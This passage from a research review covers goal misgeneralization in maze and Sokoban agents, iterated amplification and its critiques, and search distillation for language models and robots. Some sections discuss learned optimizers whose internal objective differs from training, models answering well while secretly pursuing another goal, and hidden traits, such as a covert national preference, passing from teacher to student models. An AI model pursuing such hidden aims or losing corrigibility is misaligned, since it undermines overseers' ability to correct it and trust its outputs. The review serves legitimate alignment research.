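*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measures how common such corrective experience has to be. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour. They used three small grid games: one where the cheese is usually in a corner, one where it is usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests.

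In the corner and keys games, agents trained on randomly sampled levels pursued the proxy until it differed from the goal in about 10% of the levels. In the dish game, 1% was enough to stop this, so the 2% figure from CoinRun does not hold across games.

The alternative is to choose levels by regret, which here means the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own return. In the ideal version, training looks for the policy that solves

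$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

Here θ is a level, Λ is a distribution over levels, and V is the expected return. If a corner-seeking mouse misses a reward of 1 on one level in 1,000, its average regret is 0.001, but an adversary that picks the levels can choose that level every time and raise the regret to 1. The researchers proved that a policy within ε of the minimum worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels, so it can't be following a proxy that loses more than ε of return on any such mix.

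Practical versions store high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. In the corner game, all of them taught the agent to seek the cheese when the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels. The strongest version also randomly edited levels and used the true best score for each one. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

Estimating regret is the weak point. One method took the agent's best past score on a level as the best possible score. In the keys game, agents rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, so their estimated regret there was small, and the most flexible method did worse than random sampling. Choosing levels also can't help if none of the available levels separates the goals, unless edits can create one that does.

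All of these agents learned by trial and error, using PPO without tree search. Changing their training levels changed what they pursued, even though the reward stayed the same.

### A mouse with more than one aim

Langosco and colleagues also trained mouse agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region at the top right of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of these networks, which had learned from 100,000 mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. Alex Turner supervised the project.

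The mouse was tested on 10,000 new mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. In 5,239 of them, the cheese was outside the training region and the maze had a decision square, where the mouse had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these 5,239 mazes.

Its choices were partly predictable. The mouse was more likely to get the cheese when

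- the cheese was close to the top-right corner in a straight line,
- the path from the decision square to the cheese was short, and
- the cheese was close to the decision square in a straight line, even through walls.

A statistical model using these three distances predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. Always guessing "cheese" would be wrong in 28.6% of mazes, so the model made a little over a third fewer errors.

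Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several aims and that the maze determines which one prevails. Its training makes this plausible. Going to the corner brought the mouse near the cheese but didn't collect it, so the network also needed a way to find cheese at short range. Heading for the corner from far away and for the cheese once it was near would have worked well in nearly every training maze.

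The straight-line distances matter to this argument because an agent with one fixed goal that discounts later rewards should care only about the number of steps. Cheese on the other side of a wall may be two squares away in a straight line but forty steps away on foot. But the evidence for the third distance is weak. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, reports in a forum post with Turner that dropping it made no difference to accuracy in a second batch of 10,000 runs.

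The post also considers an alternative explanation based on a single formula. The mouse might value being near the corner at every step, add a fixed bonus for touching the cheese, discount the future, and not know that the cheese ends the episode. Grietzer and Turner doubted that this would fit the data but hadn't tested it. They preferred to describe the network as a combination of simple decision rules, which they call shards. Each shard has more influence in situations like those where training reinforced it.

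### Redirecting the mouse

Behaviour alone may not show whether the agent is better described as having one complicated aim or several simple ones, so Mini and colleagues examined the network's activations. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 of them, activity marks the position of the cheese.

They replaced the activity of these 11 channels with activity recorded in other mazes. The mouse's most probable move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in the other maze, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

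Next, they set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked across a maze, they took the shortest path to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities along it:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

On 13×13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average per-step probability of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. At those rates, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a detour only 1.3% and about 2.6% of the time, respectively. Squares far from the route to the corner were the hardest to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

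The researchers could also alter the two aims separately. They recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese, and subtracting the difference (the "cheese vector") as the mouse ran made it much less likely to go for the cheese. They made a similar "corner vector" by extending the maze further into the top-right corner, and adding it drew the mouse towards the corner. Applying both changes together produced both effects. But adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse more likely to go for the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it avoid the corner.

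It is debatable whether these edits change an aim or a belief. Subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the network no longer registers the cheese, rather than that it no longer values it. Even if so, the edits are evidence about aims. Changing one number can send the mouse to a new destination, which wouldn't happen if it had only a fixed set of reflexes. The network can use much of the same route-finding for different destinations, and it learned to do so from reward alone.

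### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The maze network could be steering towards a place without working out the route in advance. Sokoban gives an agent more reason to plan. The player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a DRC agent, a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. The agent has a memory laid out like the board and updates it three times before each move. This lets it build on its earlier computation, which Leela's network can't do within a single pass. The agent has no search and isn't given a model of the game.

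The researchers trained linear probes to predict, from the agent's memory at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe used the activity at one square and had only 160 parameters, yet the probes did far better than similar ones trained on the board itself. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

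The agent extended these routes over time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five moves, the routes became more accurate predictions of what it would do.

To test whether the agent used these plans, they built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long way to push a box. The agent normally took the short way. The researchers then edited its memory to remove the short route from the plan and suggest the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level the long way, compared with edits of the same size based on random probes:

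| Edited layer | Walking: trained probe | Walking: random probe | Pushing: trained probe | Pushing: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits sometimes worked, especially for walking, but the trained edits worked much more often. The plans also appeared at about the same stage of training as the agent's ability to solve more levels when given extra computation time. Both results support the claim that the agent acts on its plans.

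### How the agent builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC agent. They could read its plans without probes. Some channels of its memory each represent a direction of movement, and high activity at a square means that the agent or a box will move in that direction from there.

They classed 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels of this kind. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

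The network extends a path using kernels, small grids of weights that pass activity between neighbouring squares. For a channel that means "push right", a much simplified version of the update is

$$p_{n+1}(x) = p_n(x) + w_f \, p_n(x-1) + w_b \, p_n(x+1) + b(x)$$

Here p(x) is the activity at square *x*, *w_f* extends a path forward, *w_b* extends it backward, and *b* is the input from the board. Suppose a box is at square 0 and its target is at square 5, so the agent must push the box right from each of squares 0 to 4. The board input activates square 0, next to where the agent starts pushing, and square 4, next to the target. The first update also activates squares 1 and 3, and after the second the two paths meet at square 2. Extending the path only from the box would take four updates.

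If a wall blocks the path, *b* is negative there. The same kernels then carry the negative activity back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. Other kernels turn a path in a new direction, but they are weaker than the ones that continue straight ahead, so the agent tends to turn only when it has to. When routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

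Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent, which had trained on 10×10 boards, to solve a 40×40 level by making its path-extending kernels 1.4 times as strong. The necessary paths are much longer on the larger level, so this result is hard to explain if the agent had only memorized what to do in familiar positions. The team also found path-extending kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

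### Planners without planning targets

These results show that a network can learn to plan without training on a planner's output. The Sokoban agents learned from reward, and they learned part of a model of the game, since their kernels encode where each push moves a box. According to Bush and colleagues, DRC agents even outperform MuZero in Sokoban.

The carry-over hypothesis could still be true, but Leela's look-ahead is no longer strong evidence for it. Search targets might make planning more likely, or help it appear sooner or in networks without memory. The Sokoban results can't test this, because the game requires planning and DRC's memory matches the board square by square, which makes the algorithm unusually easy to learn. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary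 agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) cites growing evidence that model-free agents learn implicit models of their environments, and describes a way to recover such a model from an agent's policy and its goal. According to a comment on *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a model-free method may train a network that uses planning to get reward, while a model-based method may produce one that doesn't.

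As with Leela's look-ahead, finding the plans doesn't show which goal they serve. The Sokoban agent's paths start from boxes and targets because the network learned to respond to how they look. If every target in training had been beside a red tile, the network might have learned to start its paths from red tiles. The same kernels would then build equally good plans for pushing boxes to the wrong place. No one has tested a Sokoban agent this way, so the experiments show that it plans but not how its goal would generalize.

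### Would Dreamer find the cheese?

The maze results led to a disagreement about whether a better training method would produce a mouse that simply wanted cheese. In the discussion below Grietzer's post, a commenter argued that the network was too weak to teach us much about smarter agents. They expected more capable agents to pursue the cheese more single-mindedly, and proposed testing this with DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience simulated with that model.

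The baseline was the original mouse, which got the cheese in 69.1% of the test mazes in an earlier analysis. The commenter offered to bet at even odds that Dreamer would get it in more than 90%, and gave a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Turner agreed that Dreamer would learn the training mazes faster but expected it to miss the cheese in some test mazes. He wouldn't have been surprised by a result above 69%, but would have been somewhat surprised by one above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. No one in the discussion reported running the experiment.

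Dreamer's policy chooses each move from the model's internal state, without tree search. Turner said that planning with the model while acting would be a more substantially different case. Dreamer's policy also isn't trained to match search targets, so if the commenter won, that would be evidence for learning a model, not for distilling a search.

The two also disagreed about the training mazes. The commenter predicted that changing the mazes slightly, such as by putting the cheese in either of two corners, would produce a mouse that nearly always found it. Turner doubted this for many small changes, because even a mouse trained with cheese anywhere in a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner instead. But he thought scattering the cheese over 25 random squares of the whole maze had a good chance of working. The regret experiments also suggest that the training mazes could matter as much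 as the algorithm.

### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published a comparison of search-based and trial-and-error agents trained on the same goal-misgeneralization task. Anand and colleagues compared MuZero with Q-learning on new levels of CoinRun and other games, but the coin stayed at the right end of each CoinRun level.

The cheese maze would suit such a study. One group of networks would train with PPO, and another on the visit counts of a tree search with access to the maze's rules. Both would use the same architecture and the same mazes, and training would continue until both groups reached the cheese equally often. The experimenters would then test both groups without search on about 5,000 mazes with a decision square. With that many mazes, the sampling error on a success rate of 70% is about 0.6 percentage points. Differences between training runs would probably matter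 more, so each group should have at least ten runs.

Two more groups would help explain any difference. One would train with Dreamer, to separate the effect of learning a model from the effect of search targets. The other would learn to copy the move probabilities of a trained PPO agent, to test whether imitation itself changes how a goal generalizes.

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the search targets are as ambiguous as they would be in CoinRun, so there is little reason to expect the search-trained mice to do better. Runs that put the cheese elsewhere in 0.1% to 10% of mazes would be more informative. If the share is 1%, and a corner-seeking mouse takes the path to the displaced cheese 2% of the time, a mouse trained by trial and error is rewarded for reaching displaced cheese once in 5,000 episodes. A search that finds the cheese provides a correct target in every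 maze with displaced cheese, or once in 100 episodes. The search would have to look far enough ahead, though, because a leaf evaluation learned mostly from cheese in the corner could send it the wrong way.

The search-trained mice would probably need fewer of these mazes, but both hypotheses predict that, since better labels alone would be enough to cause it. To tell the hypotheses apart, the experimenters should put all the displaced cheese in one part of the maze, such as the top left, and train both groups until they find it there equally often. They could then move the cheese to the bottom right, where neither group has ever seen it. If the search-trained mice found it there more often than the mice that had copied PPO, that would be the first direct support for the carry-over hypothesis.

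## Iterated amplification: a proposal that relies on distillation keeping the teacher's aims

The proposed maze experiment would show whether a network trained on a planner's output also takes on the planner's aim. One well-known plan for building safe AI depends on the answer to a similar question. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, described the plan in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and he thought it was unclear how to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. His alternative, modeled on AlphaGo Zero, was to use a process that improves a model's decisions, train the model to reproduce the results, and repeat.

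### One round of amplification

The plan now goes by the name of iterated amplification. It replaces tree search with a slow process built from many calls to the current model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the example of choosing between two designs for a transit system. One round would go like this:

1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each.
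2. Separate copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person weighs their answers and picks a design.
4. Training adjusts the model so that it gives this final answer directly, in a single call.

In the next round, the person can give one copy a question that used to need the whole team. If every question has three subquestions and the training works perfectly, after ten rounds one quick answer stands in for 29,524 human judgements.

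| AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|
| The network's move probabilities and value estimate | The model's quick answer |
| A tree search that runs the network on many positions | A person who consults many copies of the model |
| Training on the search's visit counts | Training on the person's final answer |
| The result of the game | Nothing equivalent |

The point is to end up with a model that is both very capable and aligned, meaning that it tries to do what the people overseeing it want. This requires a chain of implications to hold in every round:

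$$A_n \text{ aligned} \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Amplify}(A_n) \text{ aligned} \;\Rightarrow\; A_{n+1} \text{ aligned}$$

Here A_n is the model after n rounds. The amplified process must keep the model's good intentions, and distillation must pass them on to the next model.

Christiano says that if the amplification step used tree search to achieve a simple goal in the real world, it would not preserve the model's aims. A powerful search finds whatever scores best on the stated goal, even if that is an outcome the designers forgot to rule out. He hoped that letting a well-meaning model think for longer would be safer.

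The distillation step depends on something like the carry-over hypothesis holding for good intentions. Ofer, a commenter on the post, thought making this step safe was the hardest part of the approach. He gave only a 30% chance that developers limited to a safe version of it could reach human-level AI in at most ten times as long as they would need without that restriction.

### Five small tasks

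Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five computing tasks. One gives the model a permutation σ, a rule that sends each of 64 items to a new place in the list, and asks where an item ends up after the rule has acted k times. These questions split neatly in half:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

To find where x goes in 32 steps, the expert asks the model where it goes in 16, then asks where that item goes in 16 more. For a single step, the expert looks up the true answer. Another task is to find the distance between two points in a network, and a third is to find the value of a variable at the end of a chain of definitions.

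A short program served as the expert in place of a person. The researchers trained a second network to imitate how the program splits questions and combines answers, so they had to consult the program only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. Ordinary supervised learning, which trains directly on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. The amplified model learned almost as quickly as the supervised one, although each question took about twice as much computation.

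The loop can therefore be stable without an external reward, at least on tasks like these. The experiments didn't test whether the loop preserves aims, because every question had a correct answer and the program had no intentions to pass on. Christiano and colleagues also said that the results didn't show whether people can split up real problems. They suspected that many important applications would involve learning a reward function from the amplified system and training the model to maximize it, which would bring trial-and-error training back into the distillation step.

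The model also does not have to copy the expert's method. Its training data contain the question and the final answer without the steps in between, much as AlphaZero's data leave out the search tree. The model may therefore learn to solve the problem in a completely different way.

### Small errors and strange imitations

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a detailed critique in 2018, published with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. He doubted that training could produce such an imitation, and he wanted to know how quickly the guarantee would weaken as the imitation became less exact.

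Small errors matter more when answers depend on other answers. In the permutation task, getting the answer for 32 steps involves 31 distilled answers: one for 32 steps, two for 16, four for 8, eight for 4 and sixteen for 2. If each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, all 31 are right only 0.99^31, or 73%, of the time. Further training can reduce these errors when the answers are exact, but it's harder to see how to do that for good judgement.

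Yudkowsky worried more about errors that training doesn't reveal. He expected gradient descent to leave a model with odd behaviour on inputs that look ordinary but never came up in training, such as KataGo's mistakes with ring-shaped groups of stones. A powerful system's own plans are unusual inputs too, so it would tend to find these flaws.

Closely imitating a person might also require a very different kind of mind. Yudkowsky points out that building a Go program whose games scholars couldn't tell from those of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, would be harder than building one that beats him. By the same reasoning, a machine that could closely imitate a person would have to be more capable than that person, and its builders would need to trust it before the method had produced anything trustworthy.

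He also doubted the amplification step. If thousands of well-meaning people each carry out one small part of a computation, none of them may know what the whole computation is for, and then their good intentions can't influence it.

Christiano accepted these as real difficulties but was more hopeful about solving them. He thought misalignment comes from specific pressures to optimize for the wrong thing, so a weak imitation could make many mistakes without working against anyone. He also wasn't relying on perfect imitation, because the amplified system should be smarter than the model it trains and so able to check it, and training would continue on whatever unusual inputs came up. Only irrecoverable failures would have to be ruled out completely, and he hoped a model could avoid those by a wide margin even if it got many details wrong.

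*Corrigibility* (2017) gives another reason for Christiano's optimism. A corrigible AI keeps people informed and in control, and helps them find and correct its mistakes. Even if it knows its overseer's preferences only roughly, it can tell that the overseer would want it to know them better. Christiano therefore expects a corrigible AI to correct gradual drift in its own aims during amplification.

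A simple model shows how much depends on this. Let *e* be how far the aims have drifted, *d* the drift that each distillation adds, and *c* the share of existing drift that each round corrects:

$$e_{n+1} = (1 - c)\,e_n + d$$

If each round adds a drift *d* of 0.01 and corrects none of it, the total drift reaches 0.5 after 50 rounds. If each round also corrects a fifth of the accumulated drift (*c* = 0.2), the total levels off at *d*/*c*, or 0.05.

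Christiano expects the correction to keep working unless the drift becomes large enough to damage corrigibility itself. Yudkowsky thinks deference to people is an unnatural way for a mind to work and would be hard to preserve as the mind became more intelligent. He compares such a mind to a superintelligence that reasons well about everything else but permanently believes that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). Christiano also concedes that learned corrigibility doesn't by itself protect against failures in unfamiliar situations.

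### The same answers from different objectives

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a more general argument that applies to the distillation step. They consider a learned model that is itself a direct optimizer, searching for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. If the model does this perfectly, training solves

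$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training chooses the weights θ using the objective O_base, and the model chooses its policy π using the objective O_mesa. Training scores the policy but never compares the two objectives.

Suppose an agent earns reward when a lamp is on, and the only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button and wait ten seconds. An agent that maximizes light and one that maximizes button presses will both press the button as often as they can. The reward comes when the lamp turns on, ten seconds after the press, so the training data identify the right objective. But training that selects on behaviour alone won't select one agent over the other.

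In iterated amplification, a model might likewise answer well because it is trying to help, or because it has another goal that good answers have helped it achieve.

Varied tasks may make learned optimizers more likely. Hubinger and colleagues imagine splitting a training budget *P* across *N* kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Giving the model the ability to do an amount *x* of its own optimization costs *f(x)* from the budget, but the model can then apply all of *x* to whatever situation it faces. The best choice maximizes

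$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If *P* is 1,000 and *f(x)* is *x*², the best *x* is 5 when there are 10 kinds of situation and 20 when there are 40. A general question-answering system would face far more kinds of situation. Training a network to predict people might also make a learned optimizer more likely, because a network that can reason about people's goals could use the same mechanism to pursue goals of its own. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a built-in tree search reduces the need for a learned optimizer, although Leela's network, which normally works inside such a search, still learned some look-ahead.

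Christiano had already acknowledged a version of this problem. In February 2018 he wrote that if aligning systems built with current methods proved impossible, one of the most likely reasons would be the difficulty of ruling out rare catastrophic failures. He hoped to search for inputs that cause such failures and train on them, to prove mathematically that no such inputs exist, or to examine the network's internals. He argued that a part of the network becomes intelligent only by being used during training, so a dangerous motive should leave traces in how the network handles ordinary training data.

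Searching for failures can become too slow. In an example Christiano used, finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 25th takes more than a year. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adds that penalizing unacceptable behaviour during training guarantees good behaviour only on average, and only in situations like those in training.

### Go has a final score

The rules of Go determine who won a game, however badly both sides played, and AlphaGo Zero's training uses that result to correct its value estimates. Amplification has no such score. OpenAI describes expert iteration as reinforcing an existing training signal, whereas amplification has to build one up.

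Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a Go network that chooses slightly better moves the longer it runs. One could train a second network to output the state the first reaches after 100 steps, run the first from there, and repeat. But if the first network would eventually stop improving, this shortcut can't take it past that point, because the networks get no outside signal of whether they are winning. Christiano replied that people, given enough time, would converge on good enough answers to the questions that matter.

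In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner also pointed out that someone eventually wins a game of Go. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter, Gurkenglas, suggested that amplification is grounded too, because at some point the person has to answer without help.

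The permutation task has this kind of grounding. If the model gives a wrong answer for 16 steps, the expert can correct it once the answers for 8 steps are right, and those ultimately rest on single steps that the expert looks up. In the transit example, the person answers the smallest questions using their own judgement. Someone who consistently underestimates maintenance costs would pass that error on to every larger answer, and no later result would expose it. Building the system and seeing how well it worked would be the equivalent of a game result, but Christiano and colleagues estimate that this would take ten years.

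A final score isn't a complete safeguard either, since KataGo trained on game results throughout and still misjudged its rings.

### Later tests of distillation

No one seems to have published an experiment that runs several rounds of amplification and distillation and then checks whether the last model has the same aims as the first, but researchers have tested single rounds of distillation in language models.

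Prasanna, Tay and Westover (*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, 2026) used teachers that others had trained to have a hidden trait, such as a subtle preference for one country's interests. Students trained on the teachers' answers to ordinary chat questions picked up knowledge of the trait, even after the researchers removed every answer flagged as showing it. The effect was much weaker when the student came from a different base model, the general-purpose network that developers later specialize. The researchers mostly measured what the students said about themselves, which is weaker evidence of what they would pursue.

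Amplification trains each model on the work of its own copies, so hidden traits, good or bad, could pass between rounds in this way. But the method most needs to preserve the intentions of the person directing the copies, who shares no weights with them.

Distillation can also pass on a skill without passing on much of a preference. In another experiment, Prasanna and colleagues distilled mathematical ability from teachers that had a hidden favourite animal. When they used fewer examples and repeated them more often, keeping the total amount of training the same, the students still improved at mathematics but picked up much less of the preference. The researchers wanted this result because they were using the preference as a stand-in for misalignment. For iterated amplification, losing a good preference this way would be a failure.

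*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment* (2026) compares students distilled from reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, the students' rate of toxic output was 20.28%, compared with 17.72% for the ordinary models, and their rate of stereotyping was 10.50%, compared with 4.91%. The students leaked less private information in several tests. These figures don't include the teachers, so they don't show what the students inherited and what the training changed.

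A small change to the 2018 tasks would test more directly whether distillation keeps the teacher's aims. Two points in a network often have several equally short routes between them, and the expert program could always choose one that avoids certain marked points. After each round, the experimenters would mark points in patterns that never appeared in training and ask the model for routes. If the model still found the shortest routes but avoided the marked points less often with each round, distillation would be losing the expert's preference while preserving its skill.

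## Language models and robots trained on the results of search

A search over board positions produces visit counts, which a policy network can learn from directly. A language model learns from text, so researchers have to decide which parts of the search to write down. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The search treats a partly written solution as a state and the next reasoning step as an action. A trained evaluator or a checker, such as unit tests, scores the solutions, and researchers train the model on the good ones.

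During the search, the score guides a single decision and does not change the model's weights. Training the model on the solutions found by the search then allows the score to shape its later behaviour.

They argue that tree search works best where a program can reliably check the final answer. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system inspired by AlphaZero that has this advantage. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so each attempt has a result as definite as that of a game of Go. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that AlphaProof and a geometry program together solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker prevents the system from earning reward for a wrong proof, but it doesn't determine what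 the network learns to look for while searching for a correct one.

### Turning a search into sentences

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, searched board games instead of text and tested whether the results would help a language model with mathematics. They trained EfficientZero, the successor to MuZero, on Connect Four and three other small games. It then played both sides of new games from partly random openings, with 50 simulations per move. A program turned each search into a short text as follows:

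1. It replays the move that the search chose, to confirm that the move is legal.
2. It takes the most visited of the other moves as the alternative.
3. If the chosen move's value is at least 0.05 higher, or the replay shows it reaching a better final result, the text compares the two moves.
4. It follows at most one reply by the opponent and describes only what happens in the replay.

The visit counts and values determine what goes into the text but never appear in it. One Connect Four text ranks column 4 above a "tempting" column 7 and adds that the game continues after the opponent replies in column 1, but doesn't explain what is wrong with column 7. Like AlphaZero's training data, the texts give the search's choice but omit most of the reasons for it. The other fifth of the training examples are questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

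The researchers used these texts in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to write the text itself. In on-policy self-distillation, a student and a frozen teacher start as copies of the same model. The student sees only the position *x* and writes an answer. The teacher also sees the search text *e*, and at each point in the student's answer it gives its own probabilities for the next word. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

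$$p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\to\; p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, e, y_{<t})$$

*y* with the subscript is the answer so far. The student learns to respond like the teacher, but only the teacher sees the search text. As a control, the researchers ran the same self-distillation with moves from a rule bot, a program that follows fixed rules and doesn't search.

The results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, were as follows. The games in the table are 15 that the model hadn't trained on:

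| Training | Mean score on six maths benchmarks | Wins in new games | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% | 65.0% |
| Fine-tuning on search texts | 30.3 | 20% | 34.9% |
| Self-distillation, rule bot | 33.9 | 35% | 70.1% |
| Self-distillation, search | 36.6 | 45% | 75.1% |

Training on board games clearly helped this model with mathematics, but most of the gain didn't depend on search. Training on the rule bot produced 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained in mathematics and 20 of the 30 percentage points gained in games. The win rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be if each version had played only 20 games. In that case the search-trained model won nine games and the one trained on the rule bot won seven.

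Search's advantage over the rule bot in mathematics was even smaller with larger or different models. Qwen3-8B scored 51.4 after training on search and 51.0 after training on the rule bot. When the same model could reason at length before answering, the scores were 75.0 and 74.9, although search still raised its win rate in games from 55.8% to 62.7%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 19.2 and 19.3, slightly below the 19.5 it had without training. With a different evaluation setup, the main search-trained configuration scored 31.9 instead of 36.6, a bigger change than the 2.7 points between search and the rule bot.

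Varying the games and their rules helped more consistently. Training the small model on five games, with nine rule variants each, raised its mathematics score to 39.2 in the same number of training steps.

### An aim in the prompt

AlphaZero's network never receives a description of its goal, whereas every prompt to Molfetta and colleagues' model contains the rules and an instruction to win if possible and otherwise to draw rather than lose. A frozen language model could therefore pass a reward-change test by reading the new rules. Some rule variants reverse the goal, so the player who makes the last move loses instead of winning.

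The researchers don't report separate results for reversed goals. They did compare the model's moves with those of a new search, and found that the model won more often when it chose moves the search rated highly. They take this as a sign that the model learned the search's way of ranking moves by their consequences. But a strong search usually rates good moves highly, so we should expect any player's moves to match its ratings more closely in the games that player wins.

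A better test would train the model only on ordinary Connect Four and then have it play a version in which four in a row loses. If it kept building rows of four, it would have learned the old goal as a habit. If it avoided them more reliably than a model trained on the rule bot, that would suggest it had learned from the search to compare outcomes under whatever goal the prompt gives.

### A robot that learns what is possible and what is good separately

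*Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (Saha, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to pack objects onto a shelf, where an early placement can leave too little room for later objects. Each action consists of a grasp and a placement, and there are infinitely many of both, so the search can't list them. Instead, a policy network trained on single-object demonstrations proposes batches of actions, and a physics simulator tries them out. The network proposes more actions for states that the search visits more often.

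Two networks then learn from different parts of the search tree. The policy learns from every action that the robot could carry out, whether or not the task succeeded afterwards. The value function learns to predict

$$y = \frac{\text{successful end states below the action}}{\text{all end states below the action}}$$

Suppose the robot could put a box at the edge of the shelf or in the middle. If 8 of 10 explored continuations succeed from the edge and 1 of 10 from the middle, the value targets are 0.8 and 0.1, but the policy gets one equally weighted training example for each placement. When the robot acts, the policy proposes several actions and the robot carries out the one with the highest value, without a simulator or a deeper search.

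The policy therefore learns mainly what is possible, and the value function learns which possibilities lead to success. This separation is much clearer than in AlphaZero, where the policy is trained directly on the moves the search chose most often. It is still imperfect, because the search spends more time in promising states and so affects which states the policy trains on.

Saha and colleagues tested the networks on 15 new shelf-packing tasks. With the policy and value function from the first round of distillation, the success rate was 40.0%. Replacing only the value function with the second-round version raised it to 66.7%, as the robot chose better among the same kinds of proposals. With both second-round networks, the rate reached 80.0%.

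The policy alone also improved, from 13.3% before distillation to 20.0% after one round and 46.7% after two, although it never learned directly which feasible actions were better. The gain may have come from proposing fewer impossible actions and from practice with crowded shelves, which the single-object demonstrations didn't cover. A robot can apparently become much more successful without its policy learning to prefer success.

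The researchers also tried training the policy only on successful plans, which would have built the preference into it. The next search succeeded 32.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% after training on all feasible actions. But the margins of error were 24.9 and 38.9 percentage points, and the successful plans supplied only 1,868 examples, compared with 8,655 for all feasible actions, so the difference may be due to chance or to the amount of data.

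### Packed volume as a proxy

Success is rare early in training, so the search also uses a progress score, the share of the objects' total volume that is on the shelf. This score can mislead, because a large box in the wrong place raises it immediately but may make the task impossible to finish. When Saha and colleagues replaced their search with one that kept the partial plans with the most progress, the replacement solved 28% of the training tasks, while the original solved all of them.

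They also trained an agent by trial and error, using the same demonstrations and progress score:

| Held-out tasks | Trial and error | Distilled search |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf packing: average progress | 71.0% | 90.9% |
| Shelf packing: tasks completed | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| Stacking: average progress | 64.5% | 94.7% |
| Stacking: tasks completed | 20.0% | 66.7% |

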